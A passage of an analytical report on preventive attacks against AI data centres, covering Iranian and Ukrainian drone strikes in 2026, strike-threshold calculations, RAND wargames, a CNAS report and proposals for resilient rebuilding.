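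This was close to the situation that the hostage argument describes. Russia and Ukraine each had data centres that the other could reach, and Ukraine could still retaliate after losing some of its own, because its drone forces evidently did not depend on them. Yet the risk that Ukraine would attack Russian data centres in return did not stop Russia. Russia may have thought that Ukraine would not or could not do so, which would have been a reasonable guess while Ukraine was attacking other targets. Or it may not have cared, since Ukraine was already bombing other parts of the Russian economy.

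If Russia had guessed wrong, the October strikes could deter it from attacking Ukraine's data centres again. If it did not care, it will carry on. Within days of those strikes, Ukraine hit another data centre, which Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

Reprisals can restrain an enemy only if the enemy can see what would end them. Russia could have read the three Yandex strikes as retaliation for specific Russian attacks, but the Sberbank strike looked more like the next step in a campaign. Because the Sberbank data centre was unfinished and had no customers, the strike interrupted no service and could only reduce what the bank would be able to do later. That is closer to a preventive attack than anything else in these two cases, although Ukraine was taking computing power from a bank and had no apparent fear of a decisive AI.

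### What an attack costs

Reliable figures for the cost of these attacks, or of the damage, are hard to find, but the price of new AI sites suggests how far the damage could exceed the cost of an attack. The UAE is building an AI campus with American companies, and its first phase, a one-gigawatt site known as Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion. A $3 million attack would do as much damage as it cost if it ruined one ten-thousandth of the first phase. Even if nine in ten such attacks failed completely, the ten together would do more damage than they cost if the one that succeeded ruined more than a thousandth of it.

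According to the Council on Foreign Relations, data centres are hard to defend because they are big and cannot move, and hard to replace because they take a lot of money and labour to build. Operators can add spare capacity, but in both the Gulf and Russia the attacker also hit sites meant to take over the work.

But an attacker does not earn the money that its victim loses. Ruining Amazon's servers helped Iran only if it changed what the United States or the Gulf states did, and the war went on. Ukraine could at least count damage to the Russian economy as progress towards its war aims. Drones are cheap enough for a poor country to afford an attack, but this does not show that the country benefits.

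The price of the weapons also matters much less for crisis stability than the retaliation an attack would bring. Iran and Ukraine had little new retaliation to fear. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, and Russia had been bombing Ukraine for years, so neither country had to consider whether hitting a data centre would start a war. Their position was close to the no-retaliation case in the earlier strike calculation. An American or Chinese leader considering a strike in peacetime would have to take the full risk of retaliation into account.

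For the same reason, neither case shows whether exposed sites would be safe in a long, tense peace. Amazon's Gulf data centres were within range of Iranian weapons before the war, but Iran attacked them only after the bombing of Iran began on 28 February. Fear of American retaliation may have protected them until then. It is equally possible that Iran had no reason to attack them until it was fighting the country whose companies owned them.

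The attacks do show how soon data centres can become targets once a crisis has turned violent. Iran hit the first Amazon site on the second day of the war. If the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, for example, each would have reason to expect attacks on its AI sites within days, whatever either had thought about those sites beforehand. A government that expected such a war might hurry to finish a training run, or at least move the half-trained model abroad. Its rival might take this for a capability dash. An arrangement that depended on patience over AI could then fail because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

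How much an attack has to achieve also depends on its purpose. Iran and Ukraine could get much of what they wanted from a few days of failed payments and missing maps. A government trying to stop a decisive AI model needs to delay it by months, and disrupting banks would not serve that aim. Losses like Amazon's in the UAE would mean a long delay for a developer with no other site, but most of Amazon's customers moved elsewhere and carried on. A training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of suitable chips working together, so the experience of cloud customers probably makes recovery look easier than it would be for an AI project.

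None of these attacks targeted a frontier training run, and no developer had to choose between restarting one and giving up. Both attackers needed to know only where the buildings were, and could act without good intelligence about what was happening inside. An attack meant to prevent a breakthrough also has to find the right computers at the right time.

### A campus that may go underground

In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video warning that they might hit Stargate UAE. It showed a map, purportedly of the site, and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." According to DataCentreNews UK, Iran made the threat conditional on American attacks against its energy infrastructure, including power plants, so it was using the campus as a hostage. Iran and the United States agreed a ceasefire the same month, for reasons that went far beyond one data centre, so it is impossible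 to tell whether the threat restrained anyone.

The Iranian attacks helped to change the UAE's building plans. The government had intended to put five gigawatts of computing on a single ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. In September, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cited people familiar with the project who said it would now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences and underground buildings, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said only that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review, so the new design may not be final.

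Splitting the campus across several sites would lower the chance of losing all its capacity, but not the average loss. Suppose an enemy can attack every site and has a 50 percent chance of destroying each one. On average it destroys half the capacity, whether the UAE builds one site or five equal ones. But if the attacks are independent, the chance of losing everything falls from 50 percent with one site to about 3 percent with five. This is a large improvement for a government that mainly wants to keep some AI running through a war, and roughly what a rival hoping to stop a dangerous project would least want.

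Protecting a data centre may be fairly cheap compared with building one. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* cites a bunker builder whose estimates imply that an underground shell the size of a city block would cost about $200 million, roughly twice as much as building above ground. If a one-gigawatt project needed ten of them, the extra $1 billion would add about 3 percent to a $30 billion bill. The estimate comes from someone who sells bunkers, and it leaves out power and cooling. Hendrycks and Khoja consider heat one of the main obstacles to burying AI sites. Still, a company that has seen what happened in Bahrain may well decide that protection is worth the money.

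The attacks do not seem to have driven investors out of the Gulf. The Middle East Institute argues that Iran tried to do this and failed, and counts plans for 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* also finds that building continues, although OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites. The attacks may have a more lasting effect on what companies build. After its Osirak reactor was bombed, Iraq scattered and hid its nuclear work, and the UAE is considering a similar but more open approach for AI.

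This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on large AI sites staying easy to attack. The UAE has no reason to consider the balance between the United States and China when it decides how to keep out Iranian drones. Yet China could see an American-backed AI centre being built inside a mountain and wonder what its owners planned to do there. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against fortification for this reason, but they would have to explain how China could tell an escalation from a sensible response to the March attacks.

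Iran has since given the Gulf states more reason to build this way. Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reports that in October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran might attack AI sites, data centres and cables in neighbouring countries if the war intensified again. Later that month a security official told Reuters there would be "no more red lines" if anyone attacked Iran again. The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) reports that Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thought such threats were meant to deter a new campaign by making Gulf governments and American executives fear for their investments and press President Trump against it.

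An AI site left open to attack by one rival is also open to others, who may use it as leverage in disputes unrelated to AI. A partial solution would be to defend sites against weak attackers but not strong ones. Interceptors and jamming equipment might stop most of Iran's drones and still leave a campus within reach of a determined Chinese missile attack. MAIM could perhaps still work with that much protection. It would be harder to maintain with the halls inside the mountains, which might keep out both drones and missiles.

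## A rival's training run nears completion: exercises and plans for a preventive strike

A government that fears a rival's unfinished model has less choice about when to strike than Iran and Ukraine, which could have hit the same data centres a month later for much the same result. A strike on the training site achieves much less once the run has ended and the owner has copied the weights to other cities. The government may therefore feel that it has to act before a date its rival controls, as with the fuelling of the Osirak reactor.

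### How fast the window closes

Suppose a training run takes 100 days, and the owner has a reserve site that works at half the speed and needs 10 days of preparation. If the owner keeps an up-to-date checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) at the reserve site, a strike on day 20 leaves 80 days of work, which will take the slower site 160 days. Including the preparation, the model is finished on day 190, 90 days late. Without a checkpoint elsewhere, the owner has to start again.

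| When the strike comes | Delay with a checkpoint at the reserve site | Delay with no checkpoint elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 90 days | 130 days |
| Day 50 | 60 days | 160 days |
| Day 90 | 20 days | 200 days |
| After the owner has copied the finished weights | None | None |

The best time to strike depends on whether the rival has a checkpoint stored at another site, which the attacker probably won't know. If it doesn't, a strike gains value until the last day of the run and then loses nearly all of it, so an attacker would want to wait and would then come under extreme pressure at the end. If it does, the value falls steadily, so an attacker that means to act should do so early, when it knows least about what the run will produce.

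Suppose, in the earlier strike calculation, that a 90-day delay averts half the loss and shorter delays avert proportionately less. With a checkpoint at the reserve site, a strike on day 20 is worth making if the chance that the project is decisive exceeds 0.47. The threshold rises to 0.70 by day 50, and after about day 68 a strike is not worth making even if the attacker is certain that the project is decisive.

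An attacker might still do better by waiting for evidence. Suppose that on day 20 it puts the chance that the project is decisive at 0.5. Striking then brings an expected net gain of 1.5. If it expects to learn the truth by day 50, it can wait and strike only if the project turns out to be decisive. The strike would then gain 9, and since there is an even chance of needing it, waiting is worth 4.5. Waiting also halves the chance of an attack. But if the truth will emerge only on day 90, too late to act on, the government strikes on day 20. Good information therefore makes an attack less likely only if it arrives before the middle of the run or not long after.

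The owner can see the same window and has strong reason to get through it quickly. Mazarr doubts that the threat of attack would deter AI progress, partly because a state may hope to finish before anyone attacks. Such a developer could skip safety tests, or stop training early and copy the model as it stood. It would also have reasons to lie. Until the run ends, it wants its rival to think the model is unimpressive and far from ready. Afterwards it may want to announce that the weights are already in five cities, whether or not they are, because a rival that believes this has less reason to bomb the training site. A rival that expects these lies will also discount honest statements.

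### After the weights exist

A checkpoint from day 90 of a training run may already do most of what the finished model will do, so a government that waits until the last week to strike could find that the model it fears already exists in usable form.

A finished model still needs compute to run. If its owner could run a million copies at once and then lost nine tenths of its chips, it could run only 100,000. That might matter a great deal to a rival that feared a huge automated research workforce, but hardly at all to one that feared a single brilliant weapon design. The attacker would now have to hit most of the places where the model could run, as well as the site where the owner trained it. Suppose such a campaign works half the time, averts half the loss when it does, and does the attacker 60 units of harm. If the loss is 100, as before, the campaign averts only 25 on average and isn't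 worth launching. Leaders who expected subjugation and put the loss at 1,000 would still attack after training had finished, and the war would be much larger than a strike on the training site alone.

A rival can also steal the weights that bombs can no longer eliminate. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends in its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Miles Brundage, writing in the Perry World House collection, judged in 2025 that leading companies were far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their models. Theft looks much better than a strike for crisis stability because it kills nobody and can restore the balance without destroying anything. But it would put a dangerous model in more hands, and a developer that expects thieves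 will lock down its work, making it harder for a rival to check that nothing alarming is happening.

There may be no decisive run. Stokes divides the race into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases could blur together if nobody can observe a distinct moment when AGI arrives. A government would then face a long series of small deadlines. If each new model has a 10 percent chance of being decisive, none passes the threshold of 0.47, so the government never strikes. Over ten models, however, the chance that at least one is decisive is 65 percent. Gradual progress makes any particular week less urgent, but leaders could still panic if they recognize the cumulative risk late.

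### The winner's reason to strike

In a working paper of May 2025, Burdette and Demelash applied the variables that shape pressure for preventive war to three scenarios, judging the politics of AGI without forecasting the technology. They found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Discussions of the closing window usually assume instead that the side falling behind will attack. The paper's revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but compares preventive attacks, a term that can include attacks too small to start a war.

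The strike calculation suggests why this could be right. Before anyone has AGI, a worried state might put the chance that the rival's project is decisive at 0.3, so attacking an exposed site averts an expected loss of 13.5 while causing losses of 21. A state that already has AGI knows that the method works, and might put the chance at 0.9 for a rival following close behind. It has less at stake, since the rival's success would end its monopoly but not its independence, so suppose the loss is 60. The attack now averts 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 60 = 24.3, which is more than 21, so the state strikes. Its own AI may also make the attack more likely to work or reduce the retaliation.

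The nuclear record partly fits. The United States had nuclear weapons when it considered bombing China's programme and when it bombed Iran's, and Israel is widely believed to have had them when it bombed Osirak and al-Kibar. Iran and Iraq, which had none, bombed each other's reactors only once they were at war. But the United States did not attack the Soviet project from 1945 to 1949, the clearest case of a nuclear monopoly.

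If Burdette and Demelash are right, the sites in most danger belong to the state that comes second. An agreement to keep both sides' sites exposed would then make it easy for the winner to stay ahead by attacking the loser's sites, and the winner could use its new AI to protect its own. The state that was behind would foresee this and might start hiding its chips as soon as the leader seemed close to winning. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM to stop a monopoly from arising, and exposure is least useful if one arises anyway.

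The working paper's low estimate of war also depends on what leaders think about AI. The paper asks whether the AI race makes war more likely, and Jack Clark answered in Import AI, "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". More officials probably believe in it now than when the paper came out.

### What a finished AGI could do to a nuclear power

A strike before the deadline makes sense only if missing the deadline would be disastrous. Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House collection makes the strongest case that it wouldn't be, at least for a country with nuclear weapons. Following Schelling, he argues that these weapons are revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. His example is North Korea, which is quite secure against invasion even though its economy is tiny beside those of the United States and China. Even if AGI made a country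 vastly richer and gave it an arsenal of excellent drones, it would still have no safe way to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side wins even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting risk. The state without AGI can keep accepting risk after it has lost on the battlefield, and it may well accept more of it than its rival if its survival is at stake.

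To escape nuclear retaliation, the owner of an AGI would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon argues that the victim, besides hiding its weapons, has time to adapt. If AI made the oceans transparent, for instance, countries could move missile submarines to lakes such as Superior and Baikal, and if it made missile defence work, they could smuggle weapons in. An attacker that had to destroy 200 weapons, with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, would have a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. If AI raised the figure for each weapon to 99.9 percent, there would still be an 18 percent chance that at least one survived. The attacker also could not test the plan beforehand, so it could not be sure that 99.9 percent was the true figure.

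This argument can hold even if AI becomes powerful, because it rests on information that an attacker lacks and on physical work that takes time. Fearon points out that a new weapon design has to pass through factories, production lines and military training before it changes a war. Stokes writes that building AGI would not automatically give either country dominance, because its owner would have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost. If they are right, the end of a training run starts a process that a rival can watch and respond to, so the rival has much less reason to bomb anything in the run's last week.

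Persuading leaders of this might do more for stability than leaving sites exposed. In the strike model, if they valued the loss at 40 instead of 100, attacking an exposed site could avert at most 18, which is less than the 21 they would lose by attacking.

Fearon grants that a modest improvement in first-strike ability could set off an arms race even though the other side could still retaliate. He also grants that in an intense crisis, reciprocal fear of surprise attack could lead a state to strike when calm calculation would not, and he thinks this is more likely than a premeditated strike. Mueller and Brundage stress that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Fearon's argument is also mainly about conquest and coercion over vital interests. A state safe from invasion could still fear decades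 of economic and political subordination, and some governments might take risks to avoid that.

### Seeing the end coming

A government has to know roughly how far its rival has got to use the window, or to be reassured that there isn't one. Arnold's article in AI Frontiers gives four reasons why it may not. MAIM's supporters want states to watch chips, data centres and compute, which are visible, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 with its abilities and low cost. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report. The work is spread over many companies, at least a dozen in the United States by his count, and the spying itself can cause a crisis.

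In one of Arnold's hypothetical cases, the United States sees China stockpiling chips, concludes that it is surging ahead and sabotages it, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. In the other, American spies miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. False alarms are more likely when there are many companies to watch. If Chinese analysts watched a dozen American labs and had a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly deciding that any given one was on the verge of a breakthrough, they would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year.

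Even compute, the most visible input, can be a misleading measure of a rival's progress. DeepSeek needed much less infrastructure to develop R1 than American companies used for their frontier models, according to AI Frontiers. If a government set its red line at the compute used for the largest American models, a rival as efficient as DeepSeek might build a decisive system without crossing it.

A government that overestimates the compute its rival needs will also misjudge the deadline for a strike. Suppose it works out correctly that the rival's site can perform 10²⁴ operations a day, but believes that a decisive model needs 3 × 10²⁶. It expects the run to last 300 days. If 10²⁶ is enough, the run ends on day 100, when the government thinks it still has 200 days to decide. A government that knows its estimate could be too high has to allow for the run ending sooner than expected, and that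 favours striking early.

Performance tests are an alternative, but participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that definitions of AI based on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research and development, or act on its own for long periods. These are better questions, but they are much harder for outsiders to answer, because outsiders can test products on sale but mostly can't see how much of a company's research its unreleased models are doing.

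Arnold observes that the access a state needs to monitor a rival also lets it steal the rival's secrets. The same access might also allow sabotage. A developer that finds an intruder in its network a week before a training run ends cannot tell whether the intruder is there to read, copy or destroy, and its government may assume sabotage.

Arnold expects uncertainty about rivals' progress to produce a spiral, in which each side reasons that the other will attack if it thinks its rival is close to finishing a training run, and so decides to attack first. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a rival whose data centres are destroyed can still attack with its missiles and hackers. He is mostly describing a dangerous preventive motive made worse by bad information.

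Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, sees this uncertainty as the main danger and thinks the arrival of AGI might reduce it. She compares the years before AGI to 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other's intentions and repeatedly stumbled into crises. In her account, AGI could forecast how a blockade or an ultimatum would look to the other side, and rivals could build separate simulation systems that shared some methods and assumptions. She assumes moderate openness, in which governments can observe things like test results and the scale of training.

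Kreps's case for speed is that a shorter period of ambiguity leaves less time for a mistaken attack. If each month carries a 2 percent chance of one, the total chance is 70 percent over five years but only 22 percent over one year. Going five times faster reduces the risk unless it makes each month about five times as dangerous. Brundage, in the next chapter, gives reasons to think it might, since companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety. Speed would also leave less time to build the openness that Kreps assumes. Her shared simulations might help with a blockade of Taiwan, but they seem less promising when the dispute is over AI itself, because each government would have to trust forecasts from the kind of system it suspected the other of misusing.

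She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If his estimate is closer, much of her ambiguous period has already passed, and governments have to manage the rest with their existing intelligence services.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has run exercises to try to find out how officials might reason in such a crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players played the senior American officials who advise the president on national security, and a simulated national security adviser led the discussion. Staff presented courses of action, and the players had to recommend one. RAND used the same format for its other "Day After AGI" exercises, including one about a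 robot insurgency.

In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says that its AI has reached what it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The players first fear losing the race and then learn that they may have won it, which puts them in the position Burdette and Demelash thought most likely to lead to an attack.

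The players first had to decide which claims to believe. The Chinese schedule assumed that AGI was a year's work away, and the American company clearly stood to benefit from the label it had chosen. Players wanted a government team that could check such claims quickly and judge whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

The players' answers to that last question shaped nearly everything else they proposed. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously the options that might help American AI at the expense of crisis stability. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American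 lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Many players also proposed measures with little direct connection to China, such as increasing investment, loosening energy rules and giving AI companies access to sensitive government data.

The people pressing for the boldest action therefore also wanted to skip the procedures that might expose a mistake. In the strike model's terms, their belief in first-mover advantage raised their estimate of the loss and shortened the time they thought they had, and both made them less willing to wait for checks. A real government could skip the same procedures if its most alarmed members were also its most senior.

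The exercise can't show how likely an attack is. RAND's Rich Girven describes the purpose of the series as preparedness, not prediction. By the time he wrote, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. At that rate, six runs of Two Moonshots may have involved some 80 people, including policymakers, technologists and people from industry. Two hours is a short time for a decision about war, and the players would not face the consequences of their choices.

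A larger limitation is that every participant played an American. The organisers wrote China's moves in advance, so no Chinese team could see the United States go on alert and respond, and the exercise could not test whether each side's fear would increase the other's. An exercise with a team playing China, given only what Chinese intelligence could plausibly know, would show whether measures that seemed cautious to the American players also seemed cautious to their rivals.

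### A recommendation and its headlines

Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, published his CNAS report on 27 August 2026. The fifth of its nine recommendations is a scenario exercise to help officials learn "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. Two others are a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into AGI and what frontier systems can do, and diplomatic channels on AI with both allies and China.

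A week later, Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, introduced the report as a plan to flatten Chinese data centres and wrote that Stokes assumed AGI was inevitable. But Stokes declined to predict whether AGI would arrive. He asked what the two countries would face if it were imminent or already here, and found that China's pursuit of it was a messy mix of approaches in which AGI might never become the main goal. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry on a monitoring site, went further and described a proposal to study strikes as a proposal to carry them out.

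The headlines exaggerated Stokes's position, but he does include military strikes among the extreme measures the government should consider, both against data centres running a Chinese AGI and, preventively, before China has one. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Wilkins quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His position is close to MAIM's escalation ladder.

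A good argument for holding the exercise is that leaders who have never studied a strike may expect it to be quick and clean, and the last weeks of a rival's training run would be a bad time to learn otherwise. American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, and the studies gave them strong reasons not to carry one out. An honest exercise would have to include the possibilities that the weights had already been moved off the site, that the estimated deadline was wrong by months, and that China retaliated. It should also let the players decide against any strike, because if they are asked only when and how to intervene, they may never discuss whether to.

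The risk is that China may learn of the exercise, which would then have much the same effect as the public hint that Robert Johnson opposed in 1964. A Chinese developer that reads about American planning has a reason to scatter its chips and keep checkpoints in several places. By the earlier calculation, that gives any attacker more reason to strike sooner.

Chinese media reacted angrily. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha, called the idea reckless in the extreme and accused Stokes of using a technology that did not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a video report from Kankan News, presented the CNAS report as exposing America's "black hand", and its headline cited an AI expert as saying that such talk showed the United States was rattled. Another version of the Guancha article,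 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), quoted an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who warned that bombing data centres for what they might do in future could start a war between two nuclear powers.

These are media commentaries and don't show what the Chinese government thinks. Their writers did not treat AGI as close, which fits the scepticism that IAPS found among influential people in China. This suggests that many Chinese would see an attack as the bombing of a cloud company over a hypothetical threat, even if Americans believed they had destroyed a weapon days before its completion.

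The article on 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, though it said that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. Chinese officials could make the same distinction in September 2026, when no one thought a decisive training run was about to end. That would be harder if the Pentagon had run the exercise itself and the news leaked a few weeks before a Chinese run was due to finish.

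## Rebuilding after a strike: the resilience proposals of 2026

In the strike calculation, quick rebuilding made an attack much less worthwhile by lowering d, the share of the loss that the attack averts. Researchers at RAND published two proposals in 2026 that rely partly on quick rebuilding, but both also include protection that an agreement to keep sites exposed would rule out.

### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

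Mazarr published the first proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, in February. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, the opposite of what they would do under MAIM. He concedes that promises alone would not be enough between governments that trust each other so little. The United States would therefore also learn as much as it could about Chinese AI, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and above all make itself hard to hurt. It would hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, harden and defend others, and build in redundancy. It would also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect a strike to go unpunished.

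Mazarr's resilience proposal covers much more than data centres, including cybersecurity, disaster recovery and training the public to cope when services fail. He expects the danger to come mainly from a long series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or a model causing harm that nobody intended. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of these.

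Frelinger and Mueller followed in April with AGI Rideout, which proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against the weapons that a rival's AI might make possible. They want to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. They do not present the proposal as a way to win the race or slow it down.

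In the strike calculation, resilience lowers both the chance that a Chinese attack works and the share of the loss that the attack would avert. The new defences also lower America's V, since a government that can cope with a rival's AI has less to fear from the rival finishing it. AGI Rideout would therefore reduce both countries' reasons to attack, and the United States could carry it out without China's agreement.

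*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of AGI Rideout, lists hardening, dispersal, redundancy and staff protection among the measures in AGI Rideout. The reviewer objects that Beijing could interpret such steps as preparation for a breakout. In his earlier chapter in the Perry World House collection, Mueller argued that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to anyone else.

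Both could be right, because the measures differ so much. A second data centre in plain view looks like ordinary business growth, unlike one inside a mountain. Concealment is the most doubtful measure. A secret reserve site can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, and a rival that discovers one will wonder how many others it has missed. If both countries followed Mazarr's advice, each would try to see the other's AI while hiding part of its own.

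### Restarting on spare capacity

An owner with a recent checkpoint at another site can restart there without rebuilding anything, as long as it has enough suitable chips and somewhere to put them. Empty data centre space is scarce. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) puts availability at about 1 percent and reports that an estimated 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. An owner could build a complete duplicate, including the AI hardware, but this would be very expensive, and the duplicate would earn nothing while held in reserve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI sites by satellite, estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

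A large company can instead divert chips from its customers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a new 100-megawatt AI data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month. Diverting 500 megawatts for three months would therefore cost a little under $3 billion in lost sales, compared with about $22 billion to replace the same capacity. Google has ample capacity to divert, since it holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

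Other developers have much less. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres appear to have less computing power in total than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. A developer that lost a site of that size could not replace it with all of Europe's known capacity.

### Replacing a site

The shortest build times come from companies that converted existing buildings. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that it turned a former factory in Memphis into a working data centre in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months. Building from scratch takes longer. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, and the New Carlisle site had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months.

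Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American project takes 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the UAE and 42 in Germany. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the giant sites that Epoch AI tracks.

Power equipment can take longer to obtain than the building takes to construct. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the average wait for a large transformer in North America is more than two years, and some waits reach five. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more. Many American projects avoid part of the delay by generating power on site with smaller equipment, which usually takes one to two years to obtain.

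| What the owner has lost | If it has a reserve | If it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Saved model states | Hours or days to load a copy | Up to the full length of the training run |
| Training data | Days to copy | Months or years to collect again |
| Staff | Weeks to move people from other teams | Years to train replacements |
| Chips | Days or weeks to reassign | Months for a large American buyer, perhaps years for a Chinese one |
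| Building | About 4 months to equip an existing one | 13 to 24 months in the United States |
| Power equipment | Little delay if the other site has power | 1 to 2 years for on-site power, 2 to 5 for a large transformer |

The figures for buildings and power equipment come from these sources, and the others are rough estimates. The owner can work on most of the items at once, so the slowest largely sets the rebuilding time. Staff are the hardest loss to insure against, because a company can copy its data but not its researchers. Mueller lists researchers among the possible targets of a preventive attack.

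These times could be too long or too short for a bombed site. The owner would already have the land and perhaps a grid connection, and the government could move the site to the front of the queue for equipment. It could do this for one site by making other customers wait, but could hardly do it for twenty. But the owner might have to rebuild during a war. Amazon's Gulf regions were still disrupted more than eight months after the first strike, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their UAE forecasts that war would add six months to a year to construction.

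Replacement will probably also get slower as sites grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers once rented the computing they needed but now have to build data centres and help expand chip production. The rebuilt site would have newer and faster chips, which would partly make up for the wait.

### A three-month setback and an eighteen-month one

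Suppose the leading project is 6 months from a decisive model and its rival is 12 months away. The rival destroys the leader's main site, which delays the leader by 3 months if it can restart on spare capacity and by 18 months if it has to replace the site.

| | No strike | Three-month setback | Eighteen-month setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 24 |
| Rival finishes | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
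| Who is ahead | Leader, by 6 months | Leader, by 3 months | Rival, by 12 months |
| Strike pays when q is | | above 0.47 | above 0.23 |

The last row assumes that the harm to the rival is proportional to the leader's lead. A three-month setback then averts half the loss, and an eighteen-month setback averts all of it. The other values are the same as for the exposed site in the original strike calculation. If all that matters is who finishes first, the leader still wins after a three-month setback, so the rival has no reason to strike.

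The eighteen-month setback might tempt the rival even more than the table shows, since the rival would go from losing the race to winning it. If the rival valued winning as much as it feared losing, the benefit of the strike would double and the threshold would fall to about 0.12.

However, the leader would then have good reason to strike back before month 12. If it also set the rival back 18 months, the rival would finish in month 30, six months after the leader. The leader would have regained its original lead, but both countries' sites would be wrecked.

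### Why quick rebuilding also protects a dash

The same threshold limits how far the leader can safely go. If the leader needs 18 months to rebuild, it has to keep the chance that its project is decisive below 0.23. If it needs three months, the limit rises to 0.47. If it needs only one month, a strike would not be worthwhile even against a project certain to succeed, so the leader could attempt a capability dash.

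Quick rebuilding could make exposed sites more stable by giving a rival less to gain from a strike, but it would also weaken the threat of a strike, which MAIM relies on to discourage a dash. Slow rebuilding keeps that threat strong but makes a mistaken or opportunistic attack more likely.

The cost of replacing a wrecked site probably wouldn't deter a government that expected to win lasting dominance. A one-gigawatt site might cost $44 billion, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI computing in 2026.

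A middle range might serve both aims. Suppose ordinary commercial AI has a 10 percent chance of proving decisive, and a rival's analysts can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points. The threshold must then be above 30 percent, or the rival might bomb a company that was only improving its product. If the agreement is also meant to stop any project from going past 60 percent, the threshold must lie between 30 and 60 percent. With a six-month lead, that requires a setback of about 2.3 to 4.7 months.

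The 122 days that xAI needed in Memphis would fall inside this range. But the range changes with the lead.

| Leader's lead | Setback that serves both aims |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 to 2.3 months |
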